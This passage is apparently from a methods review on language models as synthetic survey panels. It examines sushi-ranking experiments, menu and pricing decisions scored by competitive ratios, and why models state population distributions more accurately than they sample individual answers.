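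Random rankings end up close to people's rankings mostly because of the matching. When the researchers pair them with people at random, the average distance is 0.497, about what guessing should give. Choosing the best matches cuts that by more than half. The persona rankings start much closer, at 0.369 with random pairing, but the best matches only reduce the distance to between 0.22 and 0.24, depending on the model. The persona rankings seem to cluster around a reasonable typical order, with too few that suit people with unusual tastes.

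The figure of 0.369 is some evidence of this clustering. People disagree a good deal about sushi, so a ranking as idiosyncratic as a real person's is fairly far from most other people's. Rankings from Min and Gomes's Plackett-Luce mixture, which captured the population's spread fairly well, were about 0.42 away from respondents' rankings. The persona rankings were closer to respondents' rankings because they were more typical than a real person's. The two experiments used different respondents, so the comparison is rough.

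The persona rankings still order about 63% of pairs as real people do, so these results don't show that the typical order in the synthetic panels is wrong. The Wasserstein distance combines errors in the typical order with errors in the spread. A panel can reach 0.23 because its typical order is unrelated to real preferences, or because its rankings vary too little even though the typical order is close to the real one.

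The models may have learned the typical order partly from the survey itself. The SUSHI data have been public since 2003 and appear in many papers, so the training data may include the finding that fatty tuna usually ranks first. A firm that asks about a new product can't rely on the training data to contain such results.

### Large and small samples

The human baseline of 15 people has a slightly larger distance than random rankings, 0.24 against 0.23. This is because the random panel has 200 rankings, while each of the 15 people has to represent 40 others, and no real person is close to 40 others on every pair.

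A small sample scores poorly even if its source is perfect. In the population split between A, B, C and C, B, A, two people drawn at random will share the same order half the time, giving a distance of 0.5. Otherwise the sample has one person with each order, and the distance is 0. The average is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.22 for all six orders in equal shares. The average falls to 0.19 with four people, 0.12 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Adding more random orders leaves their distance at 0.22.

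A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of random rankings and real people. Baek and colleagues report results for random rankings only in panels of 200, but the minimum possible Wasserstein distance for smaller panels can be calculated. The matching assigns every person to some ranking in the panel, so the Wasserstein distance can't be lower than the average distance from a person to the nearest ranking. For random rankings, this average depends only on how many of the 3,628,800 possible orders lie at each distance from a given one.

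| Rankings in the panel | Random rankings, lowest possible average | Real people, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

At equal size, a sample of real people clearly does better than noise. The real people have a small extra advantage because Baek and colleagues drew them from the 600 target respondents, so each is at distance 0 from themselves. With a sample of 30, this affects only 5% of the target respondents.

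Panel size also affects how to read the batch results. A batch panel contains 50 draws from a reply with 30 rankings, so it has at most 30 different rankings. It should therefore score worse than panels of 200, and the right human comparison is the panel of 30 people, which had a distance of 0.19. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash had distances of 0.25 to 0.26, close to the lowest possible average for 30 random rankings. Sample size can't explain the distances of 0.34 to 0.35 for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3, since a panel of only five real people had a distance of 0.29. Either each model's 30 rankings were very similar to one another, or they varied around a poor typical order.

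The panels from verbalised scores, single rankings, personas and random draws each had 200 rankings, so panel size does not explain why verbalised scores did better than the other three. Their lead is modest, since the gap between 0.19 or 0.20 and the 0.23 of random rankings amounts to one or two pairs out of 45.

Verbalised scores matched a small survey of 30 real people on this measure, which is useful if the alternative is no survey, but they didn't match the population. On average, a larger sample from the real population has a smaller distance, so 200 real people would score below 0.19.

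### From scores to rankings

The variety in these panels comes from the random draws in the Plackett-Luce model, not from the language model's replies. The amount of variety depends on how the program converts scores into worths, and the prompt is misleading about this step. It describes the utilities as any real numbers and as "scale/shift invariant", but then restricts them to the range from 0 to 5.

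Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, should not affect the results. Neither changes the order of the scores, but one of them always changes the simulated rankings. The rankings also depend on how the scores are converted to worths. If the language model gave fatty tuna 4.5 and cucumber roll 1.5, fatty tuna would rank higher for 95% of simulated people with the exponential, but for only 75% with the scores themselves as worths. The prompt's word "utilities" suggests the exponential, but anyone who reuses the method should state which conversion they used.

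Under either conversion, a model that takes the instruction literally has no reason to prefer the whole range from 0 to 5 over only the part between 2 and 4. The prompt also includes no question about how much people disagree. Some of the good result may therefore be due to the range itself, since a wider range would probably have made the panels more uniform.

### Six real rankings as examples

Including real rankings in the prompt as examples barely improved the synthetic ones on average. In the 16 comparisons between a prompt with examples and the same prompt without them, the distance fell in six, stayed the same in six and rose in four. The average change was a drop of less than 0.003, about a tenth of one pair.

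The examples helped most when the model gave one ranking at a time, reducing the distance by 0.04 in GPT-5-mini, 0.03 in Gemini 3 Flash and 0.01 in Mistral Large 3. These were the three highest distances for single rankings, so there was room for improvement, and six rankings in a prompt at least show the model that people disagree. The largest change in the whole comparison was an increase in the distance for Mistral's verbalised scores, from 0.19 without examples to 0.24 with them, which left them no longer better than random rankings.

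A likely reason is that six people are too few to represent a population reliably. According to the model that Mao and colleagues fitted to the SUSHI data, 69% of people rank fatty tuna above tuna. Six people drawn at random show a majority for fatty tuna 73% of the time, a tie 20% of the time and a majority for tuna 8% of the time. The examples are less reliable for closer pairs. An estimated 55% of people rank tuna above shrimp, but six people show a majority for tuna only 44% of the time, with a tie 30% of the time and a majority for shrimp 26% of the time. Since there are 45 pairs, almost any set of six people will give a false impression of several.

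How much harm this does depends on how much weight the model gives the examples. A statistician with a good prior estimate would adjust it only slightly after seeing six more people, but nothing in the prompt encourages the model to do the same. The prompt presents the rankings as "guidance" for the task and doesn't say that they are a small random sample. A language model that copied them faithfully would reach a distance slightly below the 0.29 of five real people. That would be better than Gemini's 0.31 with single rankings, but clearly worse than the 0.19 to 0.20 from verbalised scores.

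Verbalised scores may be especially sensitive to the choice of examples, because the model writes a single list of scores and generates the whole panel from it. If two of the six example respondents love sea urchin, a higher score for sea urchin shifts all 200 rankings. When the model writes each ranking separately, it processes the examples again each time, so some of the shifts may average out.

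This explanation doesn't fit all the results. The examples left GPT-4o's poor batch results at 0.34 and raised Mistral's from 0.34 to 0.35, although six real people would have been an improvement there too. Each method used only five sets of examples, so changes of 0.01 could easily be luck. But the results do rule out a large and reliable benefit from six examples.

### Matching individual people

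To test whether the personas helped to predict individuals, Baek and colleagues compared two averages over m people:

distance to the matching person = (1/m) × sum over i of d(ranking for persona i, real ranking of person i)

distance to a random person = (1/m²) × sum over i and j of d(ranking for persona i, real ranking of person j)

The results were 0.367 and 0.369. Using the right person's sex, age group and places of residence improved the prediction by 0.002, or about a tenth of one pair out of 45.

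This difference may be due to chance. Distances between random rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the distances in this test vary by a similar amount, an average over 600 people has a standard error of about 0.005, which is more than twice the difference.

The test could still miss a small regional effect, because it averages over all 45 pairs. For example, 60% of people in eastern Japan might prefer egg to squid but only 40% in the west, with half of the respondents living in each part. A model that put egg first for every easterner and squid first for every westerner would be right about this pair 60% of the time when its prediction is compared with the person it was made for, and 50% of the time when compared with a random respondent. Averaged over 45 pairs, this improvement of 0.1 becomes about 0.002. The measured difference is therefore about what a model would achieve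 if it captured one moderate regional contrast and nothing else about individuals.

Either the models or the personas could be causing the failure, but evidence from conventional models suggests that the personas are at least partly responsible. Even the neural model that did best on individuals in Min and Gomes's comparison had an average distance of 0.363 after learning from thousands of real respondents. Age, sex and region may be poor predictors of which sushi someone likes. This would be easy to check with the human data by comparing the average distance between two people with the same attributes to the average distance between two people chosen at random.

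The personas did change the models' answers, lowering the Wasserstein distance in three of the four models (from 0.30 to 0.22 for GPT-5-mini, for example). Baek and colleagues suggest that personas push a model to cover more of the population's diversity. The results fit this view, since the rankings became more varied but the variety had almost nothing to do with which real person preferred what. This may not matter much for a study of the whole population, but it would be a serious problem for a study of how tastes differ between young and old, or between Osaka and Tokyo, because a researcher could easily mistake the added variety for real group differences.

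Baek and colleagues repeated the test with more informative personas and a different kind of question. In auctions in the Philippines, people had bid for upgraded versions of a cocoa product with a regular price of 44 pesos. The personas included income, how often the person consumed the product, how much they liked chocolate, and how much they cared about awards and origin. The model's predictions of what people would pay were off by 22.44 pesos on average for the matching person and 23.11 for a random one, while random guesses were off by 36.01. Even with these more detailed personas, the error was only about 3% lower for the matching person than for a random one, compared with about half a percent for sushi.

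## Choosing a menu from synthetic rankings

A restaurant that can offer only a few kinds of sushi needs a selection in which most customers find something they like. Synthetic rankings might be good enough for choosing one even if they don't accurately predict what each customer prefers. Baek and colleagues tested this by choosing a menu from each of their synthetic panels and scoring it on the 600 real rankings.

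*Budgeted Social Choice*, by Lu and Boutilier, describes the general problem of choosing a limited number of options for a whole population. A good selection includes different options for different types of people. In the sushi version, each customer takes their highest-ranked item on the menu, and the reward is 10 divided by that item's rank, so a first choice earns 10, a second choice 5 and a tenth choice 1. The value of a menu is the average reward over all customers. The goal is to maximise customers' satisfaction without considering prices, whereas most research on product assortments aims to maximise revenue.

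The hypothetical town shows why popularity alone can mislead. The library is the favourite of 50% of residents, the skate park of 30% and the pool of 20%. If the town builds two of the three projects, everyone gets their first or second choice, so a pair loses 5 points for each resident whose favourite is missing. The library and the skate park have a value of 9.0, the library and the pool 8.5, and the pool and the skate park 7.5. The best pair includes the skate park, although it comes last in the average order. Under the Plackett-Luce model fitted to this town, the skate park is the favourite of only 12%. The model therefore predicts a value of 9.4 for the library and the pool but 8.7 for the library and the skate park, so a town that relied on it would build the wrong pair.

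### Average and worst-case competitive ratios

The mistake costs the town little. The competitive ratio measures how little:

competitive ratio = real value of the chosen menu / real value of the best possible menu.

Here it is 8.5/9.0 = 0.94. The synthetic panel determines only which menu the researcher chooses, and the real rankings determine both values.

The ratio also depends on which menus are possible. Baek and colleagues give each kind of sushi a size, meaning the room it takes up, and limit a menu's total size to two or five times the average size. They compute average ratios for three sets of sizes: all equal, drawn at random between 0.8 and 1.2, and proportional to popularity. The worst-case competitive ratio is the lowest ratio that any combination of sizes and limit could produce.

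Nobody can try every set of sizes, but ten kinds of sushi make only 1,023 menus, so a program can instead search for pairs in which the real rankings favour the first menu and the panel favours the second. The panel leads to the wrong choice if some set of sizes lets both menus fit but rules out every menu that would beat the first on the real rankings or the second on the panel. Baek and colleagues prove that such sizes always exist if either menu has at most one item that the other lacks. For the remaining pairs, the program uses linear programming to look for suitable sizes. It keeps the lowest ratio it finds.

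This test is harsh because one bad error in a panel can produce a low worst-case ratio, even if a real restaurant would never face the item sizes that expose it. If a panel rates egg above fatty tuna, for instance, the search can set the sizes so that every other item is too large to offer and the only possible menus are egg alone and fatty tuna alone.

### How the synthetic panels did

The table shows some of the results, with the Wasserstein distances for comparison. The prompts for its synthetic panels contained no example rankings.

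| Source of rankings | Wasserstein distance | Worst case | Room for two, equal sizes | Room for five, equal sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini, one at a time | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini, one per persona | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-mini, verbalised scores | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, one per persona | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
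| GPT-4o, verbalised scores | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mistral Large 3, verbalised scores | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, verbalised scores | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 real people | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 15 real people | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 30 real people | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the worst case, verbalised scores did far better than random rankings. Three of the four models beat a sample of 15 real people, but none matched a sample of 30. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) generalises this kind of comparison by measuring how many people a model can stand in for. For sushi, that number would depend on the decision. Gemini's verbalised scores nearly matched 15 people in the worst case, but did no better than five when all items were the same size and the menu had room for two.

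Baek and colleagues say the language models consistently beat random rankings, which is nearly true. The synthetic panels lost six of 192 comparisons, which covered six average ratios for each of 32 combinations of model and prompt. Five of the losses came from prompts that included six real rankings as examples. The other came from GPT-5-mini with personas, which scored 0.69 against 0.71 for random rankings when the menu had room for two items of equal size.

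That loss is surprising because the same model scored 0.96 without personas. Personas lowered GPT-5-mini's ratio in all three settings with room for two average items and raised it in all three with room for five. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern, with smaller changes. This is probably because nearly uniform rankings show which one or two kinds are most popular but little about what else to offer. More varied rankings help fill a longer menu, but they can also put the wrong kind on a short one. Personas never lowered GPT-4o's average ratio, so the benefit that Baek and colleagues attribute to them depends on the model.

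The averages are also less reliable than they look. GPT-5-mini's 20 persona panels shared one pool of rankings, so an error in the pool could recur in most panels. The 0.69 may therefore reflect many repeats of the same wrong menu choice.

### Why distance and usefulness disagree

Random rankings have a lower Wasserstein distance than GPT-5-mini's single rankings but lead to much worse two-item menus. Their distance is lower because they cover many possible orders. But choosing a good menu requires knowing which kinds of sushi are more popular, and in a random panel all ten are about equally popular. Every menu of the same size then looks about equally good, so the restaurant ends up choosing one by chance.

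A uniform panel has the opposite strengths. If every synthetic customer ranked fatty tuna first, the panel would be far from the real population but would still put fatty tuna on the menu. It wouldn't help choose the other items, because every synthetic customer would already have their favourite. Small human samples have a similar problem. Five people have at most five favourites between them, so a five-item menu can include them all, and any remaining places are filled by chance. This is probably why samples of five people scored only 0.86 for a five-item menu.

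Baek and colleagues conclude that standard distances can be a very poor guide to decisions. The comparison with random rankings supports this, but distance is still somewhat informative for the language models' panels. Across the 32 combinations, its correlation with the worst-case ratio is about −0.67, so closer panels tended to be safer. When the menu has room for two items of equal size, the correlation is only about −0.39.

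*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026), a tutorial in operations research, recommends judging generated data by decision regret, the loss from optimising for the generated distribution instead of the real one. Regret is the difference between the same two values whose ratio is the competitive ratio. Either measure applies only to the decision it was computed for. A panel that gets a restaurant's overall menu right could still mislead a firm that wants to target young customers, because agreement on totals can hide errors about subgroups, as Tigre and Souto warn.

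### Gentler rewards

The size of these differences depends heavily on the reward rule. When the reward is 10 divided by the rank, a customer who gets their second choice counts as only half as satisfied as one who gets their first. Baek and colleagues repeated the analysis with two rules that penalize a second choice less, 10 − (rank − 1) and 10 − 0.1 × (rank − 1)².

| | 10 / rank | 10 − (rank − 1) | 10 − 0.1 × (rank − 1)² |
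|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a second choice | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Reward for a fifth choice | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Average value of two items picked by lot | 4.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| **Room for two, equal sizes** | | | |
| Random rankings | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini, one per persona | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Verbalised scores, four models | 0.90–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 30 real people | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
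| **Worst case** | | | |
| Random rankings | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Verbalised scores, four models | 0.51–0.62 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.73–0.77 |
| 30 real people | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The values for two items picked at random are the same whatever customers prefer. Under the most lenient rule, a menu chosen with no information averages 8.8 of 10 possible points, so better information can't add much. With equal sizes and room for five items, every method scores 0.99 or 1.00. The worst-case ratios also rise, but the gaps between them shrink less because the search still finds the sizes that expose each panel's most damaging error.

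GPT-5-mini's personas beat random rankings under both of the more lenient rules. Their two-item menus apparently left out many customers' favourites but included something those customers ranked fairly high. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the business. A lunch customer may be almost as happy with a second choice, but someone who needs a particular medicine may leave without buying anything.

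### When popular items take up the most room

In the third set of sizes, each item's size equals its popularity score, the value it would have as the only item on the menu. Baek and colleagues compare the synthetic panels with a method that uses the true scores of all 600 respondents and picks the menu with the highest total. With equal sizes, this method scored 0.96 and 0.99. When size equaled popularity and the menu had room for two average items, it scored only 0.56, about the same as random rankings, which scored 0.55. All 32 synthetic combinations scored at least 0.65.

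Baek and colleagues read this as a sign that language models draw on more than overall popularity. The models might capture, for example, that some kinds are polarising, or that people who like one kind tend to like another, so that offering both adds little. Real tastes have this structure. *Modeling Preferences* sorts the 5,000 respondents into eight groups. The largest (20%) prefers sea urchin, fatty tuna and salmon roe, while the smallest (5%) prefers egg, shrimp and cucumber roll. A menu of sea urchin and salmon roe would offer the largest group two favourites and the smallest group none.

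The panels from verbalised scores can't contain such knowledge, because a single Plackett-Luce model can't represent correlated or polarised tastes. These panels still scored between 0.75 and 0.89. Averaged over the four models, prompts without examples scored 0.83 for single rankings, 0.80 for personas, 0.80 for verbalised scores and 0.73 for batches. So the prompts that could have expressed correlated tastes had no clear advantage over verbalised scores.

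A simpler explanation is that the popularity method adds the scores of every item on a menu, while the actual reward rule counts only each customer's best item. If a customer ranks fatty tuna first and tuna second, a menu with both earns 10 points from that customer, but the method counts 10 + 5 = 15. When each item's size equals its popularity, a menu's total score equals the space it takes up, so the method picks whichever menu fills the most of the available space, regardless of what is on it. The synthetic panels avoid this problem because the program evaluates their menus with the actual reward rule. A rough idea of which kinds are popular may be enough to beat the popularity method under these conditions.

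A more direct test would be to fit one Plackett-Luce model to all 600 real rankings and choose menus from it. If those menus were nearly as good as the best ones, correlated tastes would matter little for this task. If they were much worse, a better language model could improve on them.

### Setting a price

Baek and colleagues also used synthetic answers to price the upgraded cocoa products from the Philippine auctions. The seller chooses one price, and everyone willing to pay at least that much buys. The competitive ratio is the resulting profit divided by the highest possible profit. For unit costs of up to 32 pesos, prices based on asking a model for one person's answer at a time had worst-case ratios of 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.84 for prices based on samples of 20 real people and 0.58 for prices based on random amounts between 44 and 144 pesos.

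Distance predicted the worst-case ratio even less well here than for sushi. GPT-4o's answers had a Wasserstein distance of 17.13 pesos from the real ones, almost three times the 6.15 pesos for answers from 20 real people, but their worst-case ratio was slightly higher (0.85 against 0.84).

The gain came largely from round numbers. People usually bid a multiple of five pesos on top of the regular price of 44, so many were willing to pay exactly 54, 59 or 64. Suppose 30% of buyers would pay exactly 64 pesos and another 30% would pay more. At 64, 60% would buy, but at 65 only 30% would. The best price is therefore often one of these amounts, and the language models' answers clustered at the same ones. This clustering reflects knowledge of how people answer questions about money more than of how much they value cocoa. Adding random multiples of five to 44 would be a more demanding baseline, because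 it would reproduce the habit without any knowledge of the product.

The advantage also disappeared when costs were high. With unit costs ranging up to 100 pesos, 18 of the 32 combinations did worse on average than random amounts. A seller with high costs can profit only from the few people willing to pay the most, so a small error in the price can eliminate the profit.

Small differences between methods are hard to establish in such tests. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) used synthetic questionnaires to choose a price and a stock level, then used the answers of 97 held-out respondents to compute the profit. Its method did slightly better than a baseline, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

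## Stated distributions and sampled answers

Language models did better on sushi preferences when they wrote scores for a whole population than when they answered as one person at a time. Researchers have found a similar contrast in multiple-choice surveys, which are easier to study than rankings because a distribution over four or five answers fits on one line and large polls measure the real distribution.

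### Three ways to get a distribution

To get a model's estimate of how many residents would build the library, the pool or the skate park first, a researcher can label the options A, B and C and read the probabilities that the model assigns to these letters as its next token. This takes only one call. But some commercial services hide the probabilities or show only those of the most likely tokens, and an option whose name takes several tokens needs several passes through the model. For a list of 300 airports, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each distribution takes 300 to 900 passes.

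A researcher can also ask the question many times and count the answers. Sampling works with any model and allows a different persona for each reply, but precise estimates require many calls. With 100 calls, an answer with a true share of 20% will usually come out between 12% and 28%, and estimating the share of a rare answer takes thousands of calls. The researcher can make fewer calls by requesting a sequence of answers in one reply, much like the 30 rankings requested in the sushi prompt.

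Or she can ask the model to write out the percentages, such as 50% for the library, 20% for the pool and 30% for the skate park. This verbalised distribution takes one call. It contains no individual respondents, but a program can draw as many answers from the percentages as the study needs. A study can also combine the methods. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), for example, has each persona state a distribution and then averages the distributions.

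If a model were consistent, all three methods would give about the same distribution. In practice they differ a lot.

### Models state distributions better than they sample them

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on three sets of questions. Two were 100 contentious questions from American opinion polls and 100 questions whose answers differ most between countries. The third came from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read well-known books. The models had to estimate the answers of a named group, such as Democrats or the people of one country. The table shows the average total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's.

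| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every answer an equal share, which has an error of 0.363. They put nearly all the weight on one or two answers. Using a higher temperature to flatten the probabilities lowered the error to 0.273 for GPT-4 and 0.296 for GPT-3.5, but hardly helped Llama.

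Sampling noise causes part of the gap between stated percentages and sequences, since even 30 perfect draws from the real distribution would have an error of 0.115. If this noise combines with the other errors as independent errors usually do, it explains about half of the gap for GPT-4 but only about a quarter for Opus.

Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the groups' answers. On the American polls and the books, the workers' guesses had an error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers don't find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because nobody would base a survey on people's guesses about other people.

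Examples helped more here than they did with sushi. Every model except GPT-3.5 improved when the prompt included the group's real answer distributions for five similar questions. Each of these distributions summarises many respondents, whereas each of the six rankings in the sushi prompts came from one person.

Ahnert and colleagues later used ten open-weight models to simulate 32 million answers to four German and American political surveys. Their results broadly support the ordering. Averaging the distributions stated for each persona matched subgroups of the population well in all four surveys, and token probabilities often did worst. For predicting individuals, however, making the model pick a single answer from the permitted options worked best in three of the four surveys. Letting the models reason at length first did not reliably help and took far more computation.

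### Why sampled answers collapse

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the problem to the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, the answer switched to B, so the instruction affected only which answer the model gave. The results also count against Horton and colleagues' argument that a model should behave like a random number generator. Asked for a random number between 0 and 1, GPT-4o gave numbers clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11 rather than the 0.29 expected from uniform draws.

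Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the odds of the top answer against the runner-up were more than a million to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

The collapse seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In OLMo 2, a model family whose developers have released every training stage, the average sampling error rose from 0.24 after the initial training on text to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. This makes sense if the later stages reward the single best reply, since sometimes giving the second best would not increase the reward.

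A model can easily state a distribution that the prompt has just supplied, so a test on real opinions is more informative. On 100 poll questions with five possible answers, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as 100 different personas and, separately, state the distribution for the whole population. The error was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the stated distribution. Giving the personas the traits of people who had actually answered each question did not help, as the error was 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

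For studies that need an answer from each persona, the researchers shuffled the order of the options and varied the wording from call to call, which cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. That drop alone is weak evidence, because almost any added variety improves a collapsed panel. But the gap between Democratic and Republican personas also came to resemble the real gap more closely, with the correlation across questions rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise.

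Another approach is to retrain the model. In Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, a small model produces a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply earns a reward of

2 × (target share of its answer − share of that answer among the other replies).

During training, if the target for the pool is 30% but half of the other replies chose it, another vote for the pool earns a reward of −0.4. Before training, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training lowered this to 4.1%, still about eight times the correct rate. The best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error. A researcher who just needs a list of answers can avoid the problem by having a program draw them from the stated percentages, as Meister and colleagues recommend. Retraining is more useful when the model has to continue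 as the respondent, for example to explain its answer.

### Where sampling does better

GPT-3.5's stated percentages were less accurate than its sampled answers in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024), where the task was to estimate how many people would call a message offensive or abusive. On three collections of messages, the errors were 0.36, 0.20 and 0.36 for stated percentages and 0.12, 0.07 and 0.22 for answers sampled at the best temperature.

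The likely reason is that the human raters often agreed. They were unanimous on 69%, 86% and 42% of the messages in the three collections. If everyone finds a message harmless, a model that always answers "no" matches them exactly, while one that states 20% "yes" is off by 20 percentage points. The opinion questions in Meister and colleagues' benchmark were chosen because people disagree on them, which favours hedged percentages. A ranking survey contains both kinds of comparison, since nearly everyone may prefer option A to option B while opinion is divided between C and D.

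Which method works better also depends on the model's training. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models did better when they stated distributions, but models trained on behavioural data tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated distributions. That fits the explanation for the collapse, because training on many people's behaviour rewards a model for getting the frequencies right.

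### When the stated favourite is not the model's answer

A model's stated distribution can contradict the answer it would give. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two in *Speak vs. Know*, using the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On average across three models, the answer with the largest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of the questions.

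Neither token probabilities nor stated distributions were clearly better at identifying the most common human answer. On a scale where an exact match scores 1 and near misses score a little less, both scored between 0.75 and 0.81. Stated distributions did better overall because their spread was closer to that of human answers. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), human answers in three opinion surveys averaged 0.75, token probabilities 0.32 and stated distributions 0.85, so the stated distributions were somewhat too flat.

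A model can score well simply because the survey answers it is compared with are spread almost evenly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reported surprisingly good matches with Mongolia and suggested that models might have learned about the country indirectly, for example through regional media. The 2026 paper, by the same researchers, offers the simpler explanation that Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly. One model, OLMo 3.1, scored 0.888 for Mongolia and 0.892 for the United States, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia but only 0.800 for the United States, so the model improved on equal shares far less for Mongolia. Random sushi rankings scored well for a similar reason.

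Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

combined share = w × token probability + (1 − w) × stated share.

In an example about the importance of family, the stated shares are 40% for "very important" and 35% for "rather important", while the token probabilities are 21% and 65%. With a weight of w = 0.4 on the token probabilities, the weighted averages are about 32% and 47%, so "rather important" becomes the top answer. The researchers fit one weight for each model and survey. The fitting keeps the weighted average close to the stated distribution but penalises every question on which the top answer in the weighted average differs from the model's own.

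Across six models and three surveys, the top answer in the averaged distribution matched the model's own answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution. Averaging also raised the distance from human answers from 28.8% to 33.8%. The paper calls this rise slight, but giving every option an equal share produced a distance of 36.3% in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, which uses the same three surveys. If the figures are comparable, averaging loses about two thirds of the stated distribution's advantage over equal shares. That may be acceptable for describing how a deployed model will behave, but the stated distribution is better for estimating what people think, because agreement with the model's own answer has no value in itself for that purpose.

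### Correcting distributions with human answers

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used human data to correct the distributions. They fitted regressions that predict the human share of an answer from the model's share, then rescaled the results to sum to 100%. The regression uses only the size of the share, so two answers with equal stated shares get equal corrected shares. It can make a distribution flatter or sharper, but it can't identify which answers the model has mixed up.

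The correction raised the match with human answers by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale across 15 models and three surveys. Most of that gain came from repairing collapsed samples. For the five main models without personas, sampled answers improved from 64.0 to 84.6 and stated distributions from 80.1 to 85.1, so the choice of method made little difference after correction.

Some of the corrected distributions may contain little information from the model. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 model-method combinations without personas had the same score, 80.3. This suggests that the regressions produced the same output whatever their input, which after rescaling gives every answer an equal share.

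One to ten examples were usually enough to fit the correction. However, each example is the full distribution of one group's answers to one question, so the researcher still needs a real survey on related questions. The correction improved scores for some groups but lowered them for others. Averaged over the five models, the score for stated distributions rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

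### Three hundred airports

Such corrections are impossible when no human answers exist. Huang and colleagues studied this situation by asking models where a traveller would fly from a given American airport, with 300 possible destinations. In a pilot, they compared Llama 3.3 70B's sampled answers with its stated distributions for departures from Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2, all 300 sampled answers were Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport. The stated distributions covered about 35 destinations.

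The stated distributions were also fairly stable. In about half of the comparisons between repeated replies, the five most likely destinations were identical, and most of the variation was among unlikely ones. But different models gave very different distributions. The table uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no destination in common. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

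| What differs | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Model: Llama 8B or 405B | 0.50 |
| Model: Llama 8B or 70B | 0.47 |
| Model: Llama 70B or 405B | 0.36 |
| Prompt: traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Prompt: regional airport or hub | 0.31 |
| Prompt: traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Prompt: with or without a persona | 0.13 |

The two larger Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the 20 personas. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. This is clear for the smallest model, but the difference between the two larger ones is, given the uncertainty, about the same as the effect of the traveller's age. The evidence from other model families is also weaker. For a single departure airport, Qwen and Mistral models of different sizes diverged by 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.17 to 0.33 for the Llama models.

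The prompt changes in the table alter the content, so a good model's answers should change too. For pure rewordings, the paper uses a different measure and reports that features such as the number of destinations varied by about 10% across five paraphrases.

The researchers acknowledge that the study used no human benchmark. They measured whether each model was consistent and whether models agreed, so a stable distribution could still be wrong about real travellers. Disagreement between two models does set a minimum on their error. The square root of this divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so at least one of the models must diverge from the truth by at least a quarter of the divergence between them. For the 8B and 405B models, that is at least 0.125 on average.

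### From shares to rankings

These studies used questions with one answer per person. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so no model can write a percentage for each ranking.

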